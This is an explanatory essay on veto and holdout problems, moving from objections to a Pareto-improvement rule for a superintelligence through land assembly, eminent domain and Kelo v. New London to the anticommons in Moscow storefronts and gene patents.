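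Cederborg's reply on extrapolation is convincing if the process only corrects Bob's factual mistakes. It is weaker against Yudkowsky's version, which also makes people more like the person they wish they were. Some of the people who say that heretics should burn presumably wish they were more forgiving, but one who doesn't is enough for Cederborg's argument.

### Moving the baseline

If the baseline is a world with no superintelligence, Bob is worse off as soon as one exists, even if it only makes a single cake or does nothing at all. After a long exchange, the commenter agreed that this objection was "100% correct" and suggested a different baseline, which was what would happen if the superintelligence already existed but took no action. Bob could not then object to its existence, since the baseline would include it. He would also have to consider that if it did nothing, its makers or someone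 else would probably try something different.

Cederborg responded with Bob2, who agrees with Bob about everything except whether an idle AI counts as someone in charge. Bob2 thinks that something that never acts is not a person and can't neglect a duty. An idle superintelligence doesn't trouble him, but one that acts and spares Dave does, so he still vetoes everything. The commenter found Bob2 less convincing than Bob and thought the new baseline was an improvement even if it didn't solve the problem. That seems right, because the new baseline removes Bob's objection but not Bob2's. It may leave fewer people who object, but nobody knows how many hold each view.

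Even a terrible baseline might not produce agreement. Cederborg considered one in which the AI makes everyone feel as if they are on fire for as long as it can. Nearly any change would be welcome, but Jeff and Gregg would veto relief for each other, and one or the other would veto relief for anyone else. Cederborg granted that the two men would have to be much more extreme than Bob, caring more about prolonging heretics' pain than about ending their own.

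### Expensive refusals and unbuyable ones

The cake fanatic and Bob are both malicious veto-holders, but only the fanatic can be compensated. Some share of the cakes, possibly nearly all of them, will make up for what the heretics get. The superintelligence has nothing permissible to offer Bob that would outweigh his objection.

With enough resources to share, even a refusal that takes enormous compensation to overcome might do little damage. Suppose that the superintelligence can share out a septillion stars, 10^24, and that one fanatic minds other people's stars a billion times as much as he values his own. If he gets the rest, everyone else can still have about 10^15 stars between them, or roughly 120,000 each. They would have good reason to resent him, but they would also be richer than anyone who has ever lived. This works only if the fanatic keeps valuing additional stars. If he loses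 interest after the first hundred, giving him more can't compensate him for the stars other people have.

A person can refuse every available offer without caring infinitely about anything. Suppose the best life a superintelligence could give Bob is worth 1,000 to him, and living under an unethical one is worth -1,001. His objection is finite, but even the best life on offer can't outweigh it. The commenter argued that Bob could not have an infinite objection to a merciful AI, since he would presumably tolerate an idle one in exchange for enough torture of heretics. Even if he would, the only thing he would accept in exchange is the suffering of other people, and they can veto that.

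A group can also be impossible to satisfy even when each member would be easy to satisfy alone. Suppose some people mind other people's cakes a tenth as much as they value their own. One or two such people are easy to satisfy, but eleven can block everything, because k(m − 1) is then exactly 1. Testing people individually would not identify a culprit, since none of the eleven is particularly hateful.

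A person can also refuse every offer without malice. Cederborg gave the example of Intef and Ahmose, who follow ancient Egyptian religion but disagree about which period had it right. Builders once used the stones of a Middle Kingdom temple to build a New Kingdom temple, which also fell. Intef believes that anyone who can rebuild the older temple from those stones must do so, and Ahmose believes the same about the newer one. Neither wishes anyone harm, and almost nobody else would mind which temple was rebuilt. But the same stones can't be used for both, and each man would consider an AI unfit to rule if it rebuilt the other temple or left the stones where they were.

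Intef and Ahmose are sincere objectors, like the angler, but no payment would satisfy them. This makes it less likely that designers could fix the rule just by ignoring hatred. Cederborg then supposed that the AI also ignored anyone's opinion of the AI itself. If the AI did nothing, someone else would eventually launch one that destroyed the stones and killed everybody. Both men would still prefer that to the wrong temple, because they would regard the loss of the stones as an accident. Such people must be extraordinarily rare, and this is the least believable of his examples. The milder version, in which two people make incompatible demands about a holy place, is much easier to believe.

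### Leaving out the people who cannot be bought

If no action is permissible, the superintelligence does nothing. That is a fairly safe way to fail if the world without it is tolerable, but its builders would be tempted to loosen the rule. The obvious way is to remove the vetoes of people who would refuse any offer. Cederborg thinks this would give control to people who are "just barely possible to bribe". Designers who removed only as many vetoes as necessary would leave vetoes with the most hostile people who could still be satisfied, and those people would get the most in return for their consent.

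The cake formula partly supports him. If designers exclude everyone for whom k is infinite, and the most hostile person left has a k of 99, that person gets at least 99% of the cake. But if they excluded everyone with a k above 0.1, one remaining fanatic could reduce what the others got by only about 9%. This lower limit would leave more people unprotected, including some sincere objectors who care a lot about how others live.

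Cederborg expected the bribes to consist mainly of control over other people's living conditions, which is more worrying than a fanatic getting too many stars. He thought the result would be worse than extinction for many people without a veto, and barely better than extinction for many people with one. The second claim is too strong unless the baseline is itself nearly as bad as extinction, because anyone who still has a veto can reject a life worse than the baseline. A fanatic could at most take away what they stood to gain.

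The people left out have no such protection. In an earlier example, Cederborg considered what two people would agree on if nobody else had a veto. One believes half of humanity are heretics and wants to hurt them. The other is an altruist who wants people to have the best lives possible on average. Both can do better than the baseline by making life dreadful for the half he considers heretics and wonderful for everyone else. The altruist accepts this because the average goes up.

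It is also unclear who should lose their veto. Bob and Dave cannot both be satisfied, but removing either one's veto would resolve the conflict, and the rule gives no reason to remove Bob's rather than Dave's. Keeping as many vetoes as possible could leave a minority unprotected. Suppose a million people insist on punishing a hundred heretics and will accept nothing else. Removing the heretics' vetoes would preserve 999,900 more vetoes than removing the fanatics', and the superintelligence would then be free to punish the heretics.

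Davidad originally asked only for plans "as close as possible" to Pareto improvements, which would allow some losses without formally excluding anyone. The result then depends on how the designers measure closeness. If they count the people who end up worse off, the million fanatics outweigh the hundred heretics again. If they minimize the largest single loss, Dave is safe only while punishment would hurt him more than his escape would hurt Bob, which would not be the case if Bob cared enough about punishing him.

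## Land assembly and eminent domain

Land law has long dealt with people who refuse to sell, and with governments that take away their power to refuse. A road or a shopping mall often needs several adjoining plots that belong to different people. Land assembly means buying all the plots and joining them into one site. If the project needs every plot, each owner holds a veto. One owner may be a sincere objector who loves her house, and another a strategic holdout who would happily move.

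### Ten plots and a hotel

Suppose a developer needs ten plots for a hotel. Each owner would sell for $100,000, so the plots are worth $1 million in total to their owners. The full site is worth $20 million to the developer, but nine plots or fewer are useless. A deal would create a surplus of $19 million.

The developer buys the plots one at a time, and every sale is final, so the money spent can't be recovered. After nine purchases, the developer must choose between a site worth $20 million and nine useless plots. If the tenth owner can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, she can ask for nearly the whole $20 million, and the developer does better to pay it.

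Miceli and Segerson (2011), in *Sequential Bargaining, Land Assembly, and the Holdout Problem*, make the milder assumption that the buyer and each seller split the gain from their own deal equally. The tenth owner then gets $10.05 million, which leaves $9.95 million to bargain over with the ninth. Applying their method to the hotel and working backwards gives these prices:

| Plots already bought | What the developer's position is worth, ignoring past payments | Price of the next plot |
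|---|---|---|
| 9 | $9.95 million | $10.05 million |
| 8 | $4.93 million | $5.03 million |
| 7 | $2.41 million | $2.51 million |
| 6 | $1.16 million | $1.26 million |
| 5 | $528,000 | $628,000 |
| 4 | $214,000 | $314,000 |
| 3 | $57,000 | $157,000 |
| 2 | nothing | no deal |

Once the developer owns two plots, buying a third would lose money, because owning three is worth only $57,000 and the third owner won't take less than $100,000. A developer who foresees this never buys the first plot, even though the hotel site is worth 20 times what the land is worth to its owners.

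More generally, let n be the number of plots, R the least each owner would accept, v what a single plot is worth to the developer on its own, and V the value of the full site. Miceli and Segerson show that the developer starts only if

V ≥ nR + (2^n − 1 − n)(R − v).

With two useless-alone plots, V must be at least 3R. With ten, it must be at least 1,023R, or $102.3 million for the hotel.

If v equals R, the developer loses nothing by being stuck with a few plots, and the second term disappears. The hotel then goes ahead in theory, but the last owner still takes half the surplus, the one before her a quarter, and so on. The developer keeps 1/1,024 of the $19 million, or about $18,600, and would not pursue the project if the architect's plans cost $20,000.

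### Getting past the last owner

The developer's mistake is paying for some plots before knowing whether the others are for sale. An option contract avoids this by giving the developer the right, but not the duty, to buy at an agreed price within a set time. If the tenth owner asks for too much, the developer can let the other nine options lapse. Miceli and Segerson find that the eleven parties then split the surplus equally. Each owner gets about $1.83 million, the developer gains $1.73 million, and any project worth more than the land goes ahead. A right to cancel earlier purchases works equally well. These results assume that everyone knows what the site is worth and settles for an equal share. A stubborn owner can still refuse to sell, but she can't get a higher price by exploiting what the developer has already spent on other plots.

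A developer can also promise every owner the same price, which limits each owner to $2 million at most. If the tenth owner then demands $10 million, the developer would have to pay $100 million for the whole site and can truthfully say that this is impossible.

Secret buying works by hiding the surplus from the owners. *The "Public Use" Requirement in Eminent Domain Law* (Kelly, 2006) describes buyers using agents who conceal that the purchases belong to a larger project, and who often don't know it themselves. Harvard University bought 14 parcels in Boston this way for $88 million. In West Palm Beach, Florida, two developers used 20 brokers to buy more than 300 parcels from 240 owners in nine months. Disney's agents in Florida bought some huge tracts for little more than $100 an acre. But *Is it too hard for cities to get denser?* (American Economic Association, 2016) recounts how the *Orlando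 Sentinel* exposed Disney's plan in October 1965. Nearby land prices soared, and owners who had not yet sold did very well.

Kelly argues that buying in secret separates holdouts from sincere objectors, which asking owners can't reliably do. If an unknown buyer offers $110,000 for a house, an owner who would take $100,000 has little reason to pretend it is worth more to her. An owner who values it at $300,000 refuses and keeps it. Her veto still protects her home, but nobody can use a veto to demand a share of a project they haven't heard of. The sellers get hardly any of the surplus, which may seem unfair to someone who sold swampland to Disney. Secret buying also works best for patient buyers in thinly settled places, and it doesn't help with owners who won't sell at any price, though Kelly thinks they are very rare.

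Sometimes a developer can build around the plot. In the early 1900s, Macy's wanted a whole block of Herald Square in New York for its department store. By the usual account, someone acting for a rival bought a small corner plot, hoping to trade it for Macy's old premises. Macy's built around the corner instead. The plot sold in 1911 for $1 million, an unprecedented sum, and became known as the Million Dollar Corner. The refusal did not stop the store, but the corner was so valuable by itself that holding on to it was hardly a failure.

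Edith Macefield of Seattle turned down $750,000 for her small house, and later a package worth about $1 million, because she was in her eighties and didn't want to move. She wasn't holding out for more money, and she had nothing against the shopping mall planned for the site. The developers redrew their plans and built the mall around three sides of her house, and she died at home in 2008. When developers can build around an owner who refuses to sell, they lose only part of the site, and nobody has to work out whether the owner is sincere.

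In the Chinese city of Chongqing, one family among 280 refused to leave the home it had lived in for three generations to make way for another mall. The developers put pressure on the owners by cutting off the water and electricity and digging a pit around the house, which left it on a mound. Yang Wu, a local martial arts champion, climbed back in and flew a Chinese flag from the roof, while his wife, Wu Ping, gave interviews. The Chinese call a house like this a nail house, because it sticks up like a nail that nobody can pull out or hammer down. The couple turned down 3.5 million yuan (about $453,000) and held out for two years before they settled in 2007. Their settlement shows that they had a price, but not that they were bluffing, since a sincere objector can have a price too. Cutting off the water hurts both bluffers and sincere objectors, and probably does more harm to an owner who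 really lives in the house.

### What developers actually pay

If holdouts are common, land that developers buy for assembly should cost more than similar land that they redevelop on its own. Brooks and Lutz (2016), in *From Today's City to Tomorrow's City*, tested this in Los Angeles County and found a premium of 15 to 40 percent. Their data followed each of the county's 2.2 million parcels over eleven years. To separate the price of the land from that of the buildings, they compared parcels that buyers joined to a neighbour with parcels where the buyer soon tore the house down. They also adjusted for location and amenities such as nearby transit.

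Brooks and Lutz estimated a premium of 34 to 42 percent when they compared different properties with similar features, but only 15 to 21 percent when they compared repeated sales of the same property. The gap suggests that part of the higher estimate comes from differences between properties that the records don't capture.

Cunningham (2013) used mapping and tax assessment records to identify lots in Seattle that developers had joined together, then looked up what they had paid for each. Developers paid a premium of 18 percent over other sales in the same neighbourhood and year, after adjusting for the lot and the building. The premium was larger for lots that made up a smaller part of the site. Lots near the middle may also have sold for more than those at the edge, which makes sense if developers can build around a lot at the edge.

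The most direct test of delay is Boogaerts and Goeyvaerts (2021), *Hold out in land assembly for residential development*, which linked building permits in Flanders, Belgium, to sales and land records for about 35,000 parcels. Plots with buildings on them sold for 17 percent more when they were part of an assembly, and the last such plot to sell fetched a further 9 percent. Empty plots fetched no premium. Plots in planned assemblies were less likely to be redeveloped than similar plots that a developer could use alone, so some projects seem to fail.

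These premiums don't prove that anyone held out strategically. Brooks and Lutz look for a surplus that competition among developers has failed to remove, and zoning could cause one as easily as stubborn owners could. If a city allows few apartment towers, the sites where they are legal will be expensive. Sincere objectors also raise the average. A developer who needs ten particular houses has to persuade ten families who may not have planned to move, and has to pay them more than someone who was already selling. Even the extra 9 percent for the last plot is ambiguous, because the family most attached to its home will probably sell last. Boogaerts and Goeyvaerts checked whether zoning, building quality or differences in what owners would accept explained their main premium, and concluded that they did not. But holdout theory also predicts that the premium rises with the number of plots, and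 they found no significant increase.

The bias can go the other way as well. The Los Angeles and Seattle studies observe completed assemblies, so an owner who asked for so much that the developer gave up does not appear in the figures. That may be why real premiums are around a fifth while the tenth hotel owner could ask for a hundred times her minimum. But the hotel model also gives the developer nowhere else to go, and most developers can look at another street. (Laboratory experiments can tell the two kinds of owner apart, because the experimenter decides what each seller's plot is worth to them.)

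### Replacing the veto with a price

Governments can overcome holdouts with eminent domain, the power to take private property for public use in return for compensation. In a 1972 article, the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed gave the standard account of what this power changes. Under a property rule, nobody can take a thing without its owner's consent, so the owner sets the price. Under a liability rule, someone can take it without consent by paying a price that others set, usually a court. Ordinary house sales follow a property rule, but eminent domain puts the house under a liability rule, so the owner loses the veto and keeps only a right to be paid.

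In one example, 1,000 people each own a parcel of land that they value at $8,000, for a total of $8 million. The 100,000 residents of a nearby town would pay $100 each, or $10 million in all, to turn the land into a park. The owners may hold out for a share of the $2 million surplus. The residents may also understate what the park is worth to them, hoping their neighbours will pay for it. According to Miceli (2009), taxation deals with the people who won't contribute, and eminent domain deals with the people who won't sell.

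The legal scholar Thomas Merrill argued in 1986 that eminent domain belongs in thin markets, where the buyer needs particular land and its owners can therefore charge a monopoly price. A pipeline, for example, has to cross the land between its two ends. A government that needs an ordinary office can rent from many landlords and should pay what they ask. Merrill wanted courts to look harder at a taking when owners were strongly attached to their property, when private parties stood to capture the gains, or when the government had needlessly avoided an ordinary purchase.

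These cautions matter because a liability rule can be abused too. Suppose a house would sell for $200,000, its owner values it at $300,000, and a developer could make $250,000 from the land. No voluntary sale would happen, and none should, because the property is worth more to the owner than to the developer. If the city takes the house for the developer at its market price, the developer gains $50,000 and the owner loses $100,000.

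Kelly adds that the developer often doesn't pay even the market price, because the government covers the cost of the taking. A private company can gain a great deal from land that costs it nothing, so it has a strong incentive to lobby for more takings. One Florida county took a family's home to build a golf course. The family later learned that the county would not demolish the house, because the golf course manager was going to live in it. A court upheld the taking as a public necessity.

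Kelly would reserve eminent domain for projects such as roads, where public debate makes secrecy impossible, and leave private developers to buy land secretly through agents. *Private takings*, a theoretical paper, concludes that eminent domain does better than voluntary purchase only when the holdout problem is severe, partly because owners who have lost their bargaining power make worse decisions about investing in their property. A less drastic approach is to let a large majority of owners sell on behalf of everyone, which gives the veto to the neighbourhood rather than the government.

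### Kelo v. New London

The best-known dispute over eminent domain for private development began in New London, Connecticut, a city of about 24,000 people. The facts below come from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005). In 1996 the federal government closed a naval research centre in the city that had employed more than 1,500 people, and by 1998 the city's unemployment rate was nearly twice the state's. In February 1998 the drug company Pfizer announced a $300 million research facility next to the Fort Trumbull neighbourhood, and the city hoped to attract other businesses to the area. A private nonprofit, the New London Development Corporation, drew up a 90-acre plan with a hotel, shops, offices, a marina and about 80 new homes, and predicted that it would create more than 1,000 jobs.

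The area had about 115 private properties, and the corporation bought most of the land it wanted from willing sellers. Nine owners, who held 15 properties, refused to sell. Susette Kelo had moved there in 1997 and fixed up her house, and she loved its view of the water. Wilhelmina Dery had lived in her house since she was born in 1918. Owners or their relatives lived in ten of the properties, and the other five were investments. Nobody claimed that any of the buildings were in poor condition. In November 2000, the corporation began proceedings to take the 15 properties in the city's name.

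The owners sued under the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property "for public use, without just compensation". They argued that economic development was not a public use. The trial court protected 11 of the 15 properties, but Connecticut's supreme court allowed the city to take them all.

On June 23, 2005, the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the city. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that a government may not take A's property merely to give it to B, even if it pays A. But the Court had long read "public use" to mean "public purpose", and the majority held that creating jobs and tax revenue was such a purpose. The city had adopted a carefully considered plan before it knew who most of the private beneficiaries would be. The majority refused to require proof that the benefits would arrive, or to judge whether the project needed each plot. In a footnote, the Court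 quoted an earlier opinion that the Takings Clause largely lets the government "do what it wants so long as it pays the charge", which fairly describes a liability rule.

Justice Anthony Kennedy joined the majority but wrote separately that courts should strike down a taking if its public benefits were only a pretext for favouring a particular company. He found no sign of that in New London, where the city had chosen its developer from a group of applicants.

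Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for the four dissenters, said the decision let governments transfer any private property to another owner who might "upgrade" it. Nearly any new business brings in some taxes or jobs, so in her view the words "for public use" no longer ruled anything out. Earlier cases had let governments transfer property when its existing use was harming the public, and nobody claimed that Dery's house was doing so. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in his own dissent that the majority's test gave courts no principled line to apply and would hurt poor communities most.

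The nine owners may not have been strategic holdouts. Dery, at least, looks like a sincere objector, and several years of litigation would be a strange way to negotiate. The owners also may not have been blocking the project. Eleven of the 15 properties were on a 2.4-acre site that the plan set aside for parking or shops to serve a park, or for supporting a marina, and the hotel was planned for a different site. The city's developer also expected to lease some of the land for 99 years at $1 a year, which is the kind of bargain Kelly warns about.

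Three dissenting judges in Connecticut had wanted clear and convincing evidence that the development would deliver its benefits, and it failed to deliver them. Governments spent more than $100 million on the project, but the land the city took stood empty for most of the next two decades. Pfizer announced in 2009 that it was leaving, and the submarine builder General Dynamics Electric Boat bought its building for $55 million the following year. The failure doesn't show that every such project is a mistake, but a private buyer who paid Dery's price would at least have risked its own money.

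Two surveys found 81 percent and 95 percent of people opposed to the ruling. The majority had pointed out that states could set stricter limits, and more than forty did, according to an advisory committee to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights. Alabama was among the first, with a 2005 law against ordinary takings for economic development. Some states amended their constitutions. But many of the new laws still let cities take "blighted" property, and a loose definition of blight can cover a house in good condition. The federal rule still stands, as Rogers (2026) complained in *Your Castle, Their Plans*.

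### Are owners underpaid?

American courts usually define just compensation as fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller, but owners don't reliably get even that. The economist Patricia Munch reported in 1976 that, in Chicago's urban renewal projects of the 1960s, owners of expensive properties tended to receive more than market value and owners of cheap ones less. One likely reason is that a lawyer costs about the same for both, so fighting for another 10 percent is worthwhile only on an expensive property.

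Yun-chien Chang later studied settlements between New York City and owners whose property the city took from 1990 to 2002, using ordinary sales to estimate what each property was worth. Most owners got less than the estimate, a minority got more, and few got close to it. Errors in the estimates would make both underpayment and overpayment look more common than they were, but random errors alone should produce about as many overpaid owners as underpaid ones.

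Even an accurate market price is too little for many owners. Most homeowners could sell at roughly the market price and choose not to, so presumably their homes are worth more to them than that, if only because moving is a nuisance. Neither Munch nor Chang measured this extra value, and courts generally ignore it because they can't observe it. They can't rely on asking owners, who would exaggerate their attachment if they expected to be paid for it. Some proposals would discourage this by making owners name a price in advance and pay tax on it. Courts also usually exclude from compensation any rise in value that the project itself creates, so the owner gets no share of the surplus.

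If, as the assembly studies suggest, owners who sell voluntarily get 15 to 40 percent more than the ordinary price of their land, then an owner who receives only market value loses roughly that much, whether the extra reflects attachment or bargaining power. Michigan amended its constitution in 2006 to require at least 125 percent of market value when a government takes someone's main home. A fixed bonus like this would satisfy an owner with a mild attachment, but probably not someone like Dery.

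Two recent cases could reduce what some owners receive for their property. In June 2026, in *Pung v. Isabella County*, the Supreme Court let local governments pay far less than fair market value for property they seize over unpaid taxes. The ruling concerns tax foreclosure rather than eminent domain, and Somin (2026) condemned it in *Supreme Court Issues Terrible Takings Decision in Pung v. Isabella County*. The other case will decide whether federal or state law determines what gas companies must pay when they take land for pipelines. The justices seemed to favour federal law at the hearing, according to Law360's *Justices Signal Support For Feds In Pipeline Payout Fight*. Many states let courts make the company pay the owner's legal fees, so a federal standard could leave some landowners with less money.

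## The tragedy of the anticommons in Moscow shops and gene patents

In the early 1990s, many Moscow storefronts stood empty while traders sold goods from kiosks on the pavement outside. In *The Tragedy of the Anticommons* (1998), the legal scholar Michael Heller traced this to the way Russia divided up property rights as it left socialism. An anticommons is a resource that goes underused because too many people can each exclude the others from it. A single Moscow shop could have several owners because different bodies held the separate rights that normally make up ownership. This differs from a hotel site made up of ten plots, where the developer may have to deal with ten owners.

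The old state shop's staff, as a workers' collective, typically had the right to occupy the premises. A property committee, the local council and the building's maintenance organisation could each have a say over a sale or lease. Planning officials could block a new use, and several public bodies shared the income. Anyone who wanted to open a shop needed all of them to agree, while a kiosk trader needed fewer permissions.

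Some storefronts opened after an entrepreneur had collected the missing rights one by one, sometimes with bribes. Heller called this process "brutal and slow". It was easier to assemble the rights to Moscow's communal apartments, where several families each had a room and shared a kitchen. Any family could block the sale of the whole apartment, but a broker could often get them all to agree by finding each family a home of its own. Shops were harder because an official who approved a lease couldn't legally keep the rent, and so had less to gain from agreeing.

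### Nine owners of one parking lot

The French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot had worked out the economics in 1838, using the example of brass, which is made from copper and zinc. He showed that if one company has a monopoly on copper and another on zinc, they charge more in total than a single company that owned both, and earn less. *Symmetric Tragedies* (Buchanan and Yoon, 2000) applied the same mathematics to rights to exclude people from a resource. (James Buchanan also co-wrote *The Calculus of Consent*.) In its example, drivers want to use a parking lot beside a village. One owner sells green tickets, another sells red ones, and a driver needs both.

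Suppose 100 drivers would use the lot if it were free, and each dollar added to the price drives away ten of them. A single owner earns the most by charging $5, which brings in 50 cars and $250. Now suppose two owners set their fees separately. If a red ticket costs $5, the green owner earns the most by charging $2.50. The red owner then earns more by dropping to $3.75, and they keep adjusting until both charge $3.33. Parking now costs $6.67, only 33 drivers come, and the owners earn $222 between them.

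For the general case, measure prices as a share of the most that any driver would pay, and use as a share of the drivers who would come for free. Demand is then 1 − P, where P is the total price. If one owner charges p and the others charge S between them, she earns

p(1 − S − p),

which is largest when p = (1 − S)/2. With n identical owners, S = (n − 1)p. Substituting this gives p = 1/(n + 1), so the total price is n/(n + 1), use is 1/(n + 1), and the owners' combined income is n/(n + 1)².

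| Owners | Fee each owner charges | Total price | Cars | Owners' combined income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.00 | $5.00 | 50 | $250 |
| 2 | $3.33 | $6.67 | 33 | $222 |
| 3 | $2.50 | $7.50 | 25 | $188 |
| 9 | $1.00 | $9.00 | 10 | $90 |
| 99 | $0.10 | $9.90 | 1 | $10 |

With nine owners, a driver who gives up and goes elsewhere costs them $9 in total, but the owner whose fee finally put the driver off loses only $1. When setting her fee, each owner ignores the $8 that the others would lose.

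None of this requires malice or secrets. The owners want only income and know exactly what drivers will pay. A driver can get a refund on one ticket if the other costs too much, so no driver has money sunk in a half-finished purchase, as a land developer might. The owners could nearly triple their income if they all charged less, but no owner gains by cutting their price alone.

The lot can even end up empty. If both owners in the two-owner version charge $10, neither can attract any cars by cutting her own fee, because the other owner's ticket alone costs more than the lot is worth to anybody. An empty lot resembles the Moscow storefronts more closely than a lot with ten cars in it does.

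The name "anticommons" comes from the tragedy of the commons, in which too many people may use a pasture and nobody may keep the others out. Buchanan and Yoon show that the two tragedies can waste exactly the same amount. If two people may each admit cars to the lot but neither can exclude the other's, it fills with 67 cars at $3.33 each, which again brings in $222. The ideal number in their model is 50, because more cars would crowd the lot. An invention doesn't get crowded, so even a single patent owner keeps out people who could have used it without hindering anyone else, and each additional owner keeps out more.

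### A hundred patents on one receptor

In 1998 Heller and another legal scholar, Rebecca Eisenberg, predicted in the journal *Science* that the same thing could happen to medical research. American universities had begun to patent discoveries they used to publish freely, and companies were patenting fragments of genes. The United States issued about 2,000 biotechnology patents in 1985 and more than 13,000 in 2000. A company developing a drug might need licences for dozens of research tools, each from a different owner, and the royalties could add up to more than the drug was worth.

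Heller and Eisenberg thought medicine was especially prone to this because the owners, such as universities, start-ups and chemical companies, have different aims and negotiate differently. Nobody knows what an early discovery will be worth, so each owner can also sincerely overrate their own. One of their examples was the adrenergic receptor, a protein that many drugs act on, which appeared in more than 100 patents.

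When two other researchers repeated that search, they found 135 patents but concluded after a quick review that a company testing drugs on the receptor would need few licences, if any. Walsh, Arora and Cohen (2003), in *Effects of Research Tool Patents and Licensing on Biomedical Innovation*, heard much the same in 70 interviews with lawyers, managers and scientists, most of them at drug companies, biotechnology firms and universities. A search might turn up hundreds of patents, but a complicated project would have to deal seriously with perhaps 6 to 12, and a typical one with none. Royalties on all the research tools behind a drug usually came to between 1 and 5 percent of sales.

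Of the 55 people who discussed whether multiple patent owners had ever stopped a project, 54 could not name a case. Patents did not stop even Golden Rice, a crop engineered to supply vitamin A, which drew on as many as 70 pieces of intellectual property. These and other materials came from 31 institutions. After about a year of talks, the main companies licensed it free of charge for poor countries. It was an easy case in one respect, since the owners gave up little revenue and gained some good publicity.

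### Mostly, scientists ignored the patents

*Patents, Material Transfers and Access to Research Inputs in Biomedical Research* (Walsh, Cho and Cohen, 2005), prepared for the US National Academy of Sciences, reports the larger test, a survey of 414 researchers in universities, government and nonprofit laboratories. Only 5 percent regularly checked whether their work might infringe a patent. Of the 381 who answered a question about using patented knowledge, 32 thought they had used it in the previous two years. Four of these had changed their approach and five had lost more than a month, but nobody had abandoned a line of research.

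Another 93 scientists worked on three proteins of great commercial interest, where patents were most concentrated. About 3 percent of them had stopped a project because of a patent.

We can learn little from this result about what happens when owners use their vetoes, although it appears to refute the prediction. In 2002 an American court had made clear in *Madey v. Duke* that university researchers have no general exemption from patent law. Scientists carried on as before, and only 2 percent of the sample had begun checking for patents since the ruling. Patent owners mostly left them alone, because lawsuits are expensive and academic laboratories have no profits to seize. Many companies infringed too, and the German researchers in a similar study spoke of using patented tools "behind locked laboratory doors".

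Interviewees also described lawful ways around a patent. Researchers invented substitutes, used public databases, moved work to countries where the patent didn't apply, or persuaded a court to strike it down. These methods can work even when owners enforce their patents, but only because the veto has limits. If researchers needed an owner's consent for every possible route to a drug, in every country, they would have no way to invent around the patent.

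### When doing nothing is enough to refuse

The same researchers had much more trouble getting physical materials, such as cell lines or genetically altered mice, from other laboratories. In the 2005 survey, 19 percent said someone had turned down their latest request. About one scientist in 14 abandoned a project each year because another academic didn't supply something. Cohen and Walsh (2008), in *Real Impediments to Academic Biomedical Research*, concluded that academics rarely use patents to exclude each other and can do so more easily through secrecy or by withholding materials.

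Eisenberg (2008), in *Noncompliance, Nonenforcement, Nonproblem?*, explained the difference by asking who has to act first. A patent owner has to discover the infringement and sue, so the research goes ahead if the owner does nothing. But a scientist who needs someone else's mouse can't start until the owner hands it over. Delay and legal expense therefore protect the scientist in the patent case and the owner in the mouse case. Eisenberg called this the burden of inertia, and noted that a rule-maker could shift it without changing who owns what.

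Material requests are an imperfect test of the anticommons, since a scientist usually needs a material from only one laboratory. The refusals also often had ordinary motives. Scientists were more likely to refuse when they had many competitors or received many requests relative to their budget, and whether the material was patented made no significant difference.

Genetic testing is a better guide to what patents do when owners enforce them. A laboratory that sells a test has to advertise it, so the patent owner can easily find out, and the test earns enough to be worth suing over. Eisenberg describes telephone interviews with the directors of 132 American testing laboratories. Patent holders had contacted 65 percent of them about possible infringement. Because of a patent or licence, a quarter had stopped offering a test and 53 percent had decided not to develop one. But a single stubborn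 owner could explain many of these cases. For example, Myriad Genetics controlled the main patents on two genes linked to breast cancer. The figures show how much damage an enforced veto can do, but not whether having many owners caused it.

The US Supreme Court removed this veto in *Association for Molecular Pathology v. Myriad Genetics* (2013), ruling that nobody can patent naturally occurring DNA. Other laboratories quickly announced their own breast cancer tests.

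Later work on the human genome fits Eisenberg's explanation. In 2013 the economist Heidi Williams studied genes that the company Celera had sequenced first and kept in a database under contract. Research and product development on those genes were 20 to 30 percent lower than on similar genes in the public domain. In a 2019 paper, Williams and Bhaven Sampat found that gene patents had, on average, no measurable effect on later research. Scientists had to get the data from Celera, whereas patented genes were already in published papers. The two studies differ in other ways, and Celera was only one owner, but the contrast is hard to explain if only formal rights to exclude matter.

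### Projects that nobody starts

Surveys of active researchers can miss the worst damage because abandoned projects are harder to see than Moscow's empty shops. In *Gridlock Economy*, written for the bookseller Porchlight, Heller noted that "innovators don't advertise the projects they abandon". A biotechnology lawyer told Walsh, Arora and Cohen that when the patents on a new idea looked too formidable, the project never started.

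Walsh and colleagues doubted that this happened often. They argued that companies can't foresee every tool a project will need, so if patents blocked many projects, some companies would run into them partway through. That is reasonable, but a company that screens carefully at the start could avoid most of these cases. In the 2005 survey, 3 percent of academics said that too many patents had been an important reason not to pursue a project, and 10 percent said the same of unreasonable terms. The surveys included far fewer people who decide which drugs a company will develop.

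Patents also add legal work to projects that succeed. At one large drug company, a lawyer handled about eight projects in conventional drugs but only about two in biotechnology, where licensing was more complicated.

In a 2021 paper, Bronwyn Hall, Georg von Graevenitz and Christian Helmers studied British firms and patent thickets, which are dense webs of overlapping patents with different owners. They found that fewer firms took out their first patent in fields with denser thickets, after allowing for how complex and promising each field was. A survey of scientists would not detect this kind of loss, although a firm that stays out of one field may do something just as useful in another.

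People now also use "thicket" for the patents that one company piles up around a single product. AbbVie obtained more than 100 on its arthritis drug Humira, which helped keep cheaper copies off the American market until 2023. This is an unusually well-protected monopoly rather than an anticommons, because a rival who wants permission has only one owner to persuade.

### Pools and neighbours who meet again

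The parking lot's owners could solve their problem by selling one ticket and dividing the money. A patent pool does this for inventions by offering all the patents that a product needs in a single licence. Nine owners who pool their rights can lower the price from $9 to $5 and raise each owner's income from $10 to about $28. The vetoes remain enforceable, and both the owners and the drivers are better off.

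Getting everyone to join is difficult. To extend the arithmetic, suppose eight owners form a pool and the ninth stays out. The lot now has two sellers, who each charge $3.33. The outsider earns $111, while the eight members get about $14 each. Each owner would like the others to form a pool without her, so the pool can face the same holdout problem it was meant to solve.

Governments have sometimes had to push patent owners to reach a deal. The main owners of American radio patents were deadlocked for about ten years, until they settled in 1919 with the creation of RCA at the Navy's urging. In aviation, the Wright brothers refused to license their patent, and other inventors patented improvements. Manufacturers began automatically licensing their patents to each other only because of the First World War and pressure from the Secretary of the Navy.

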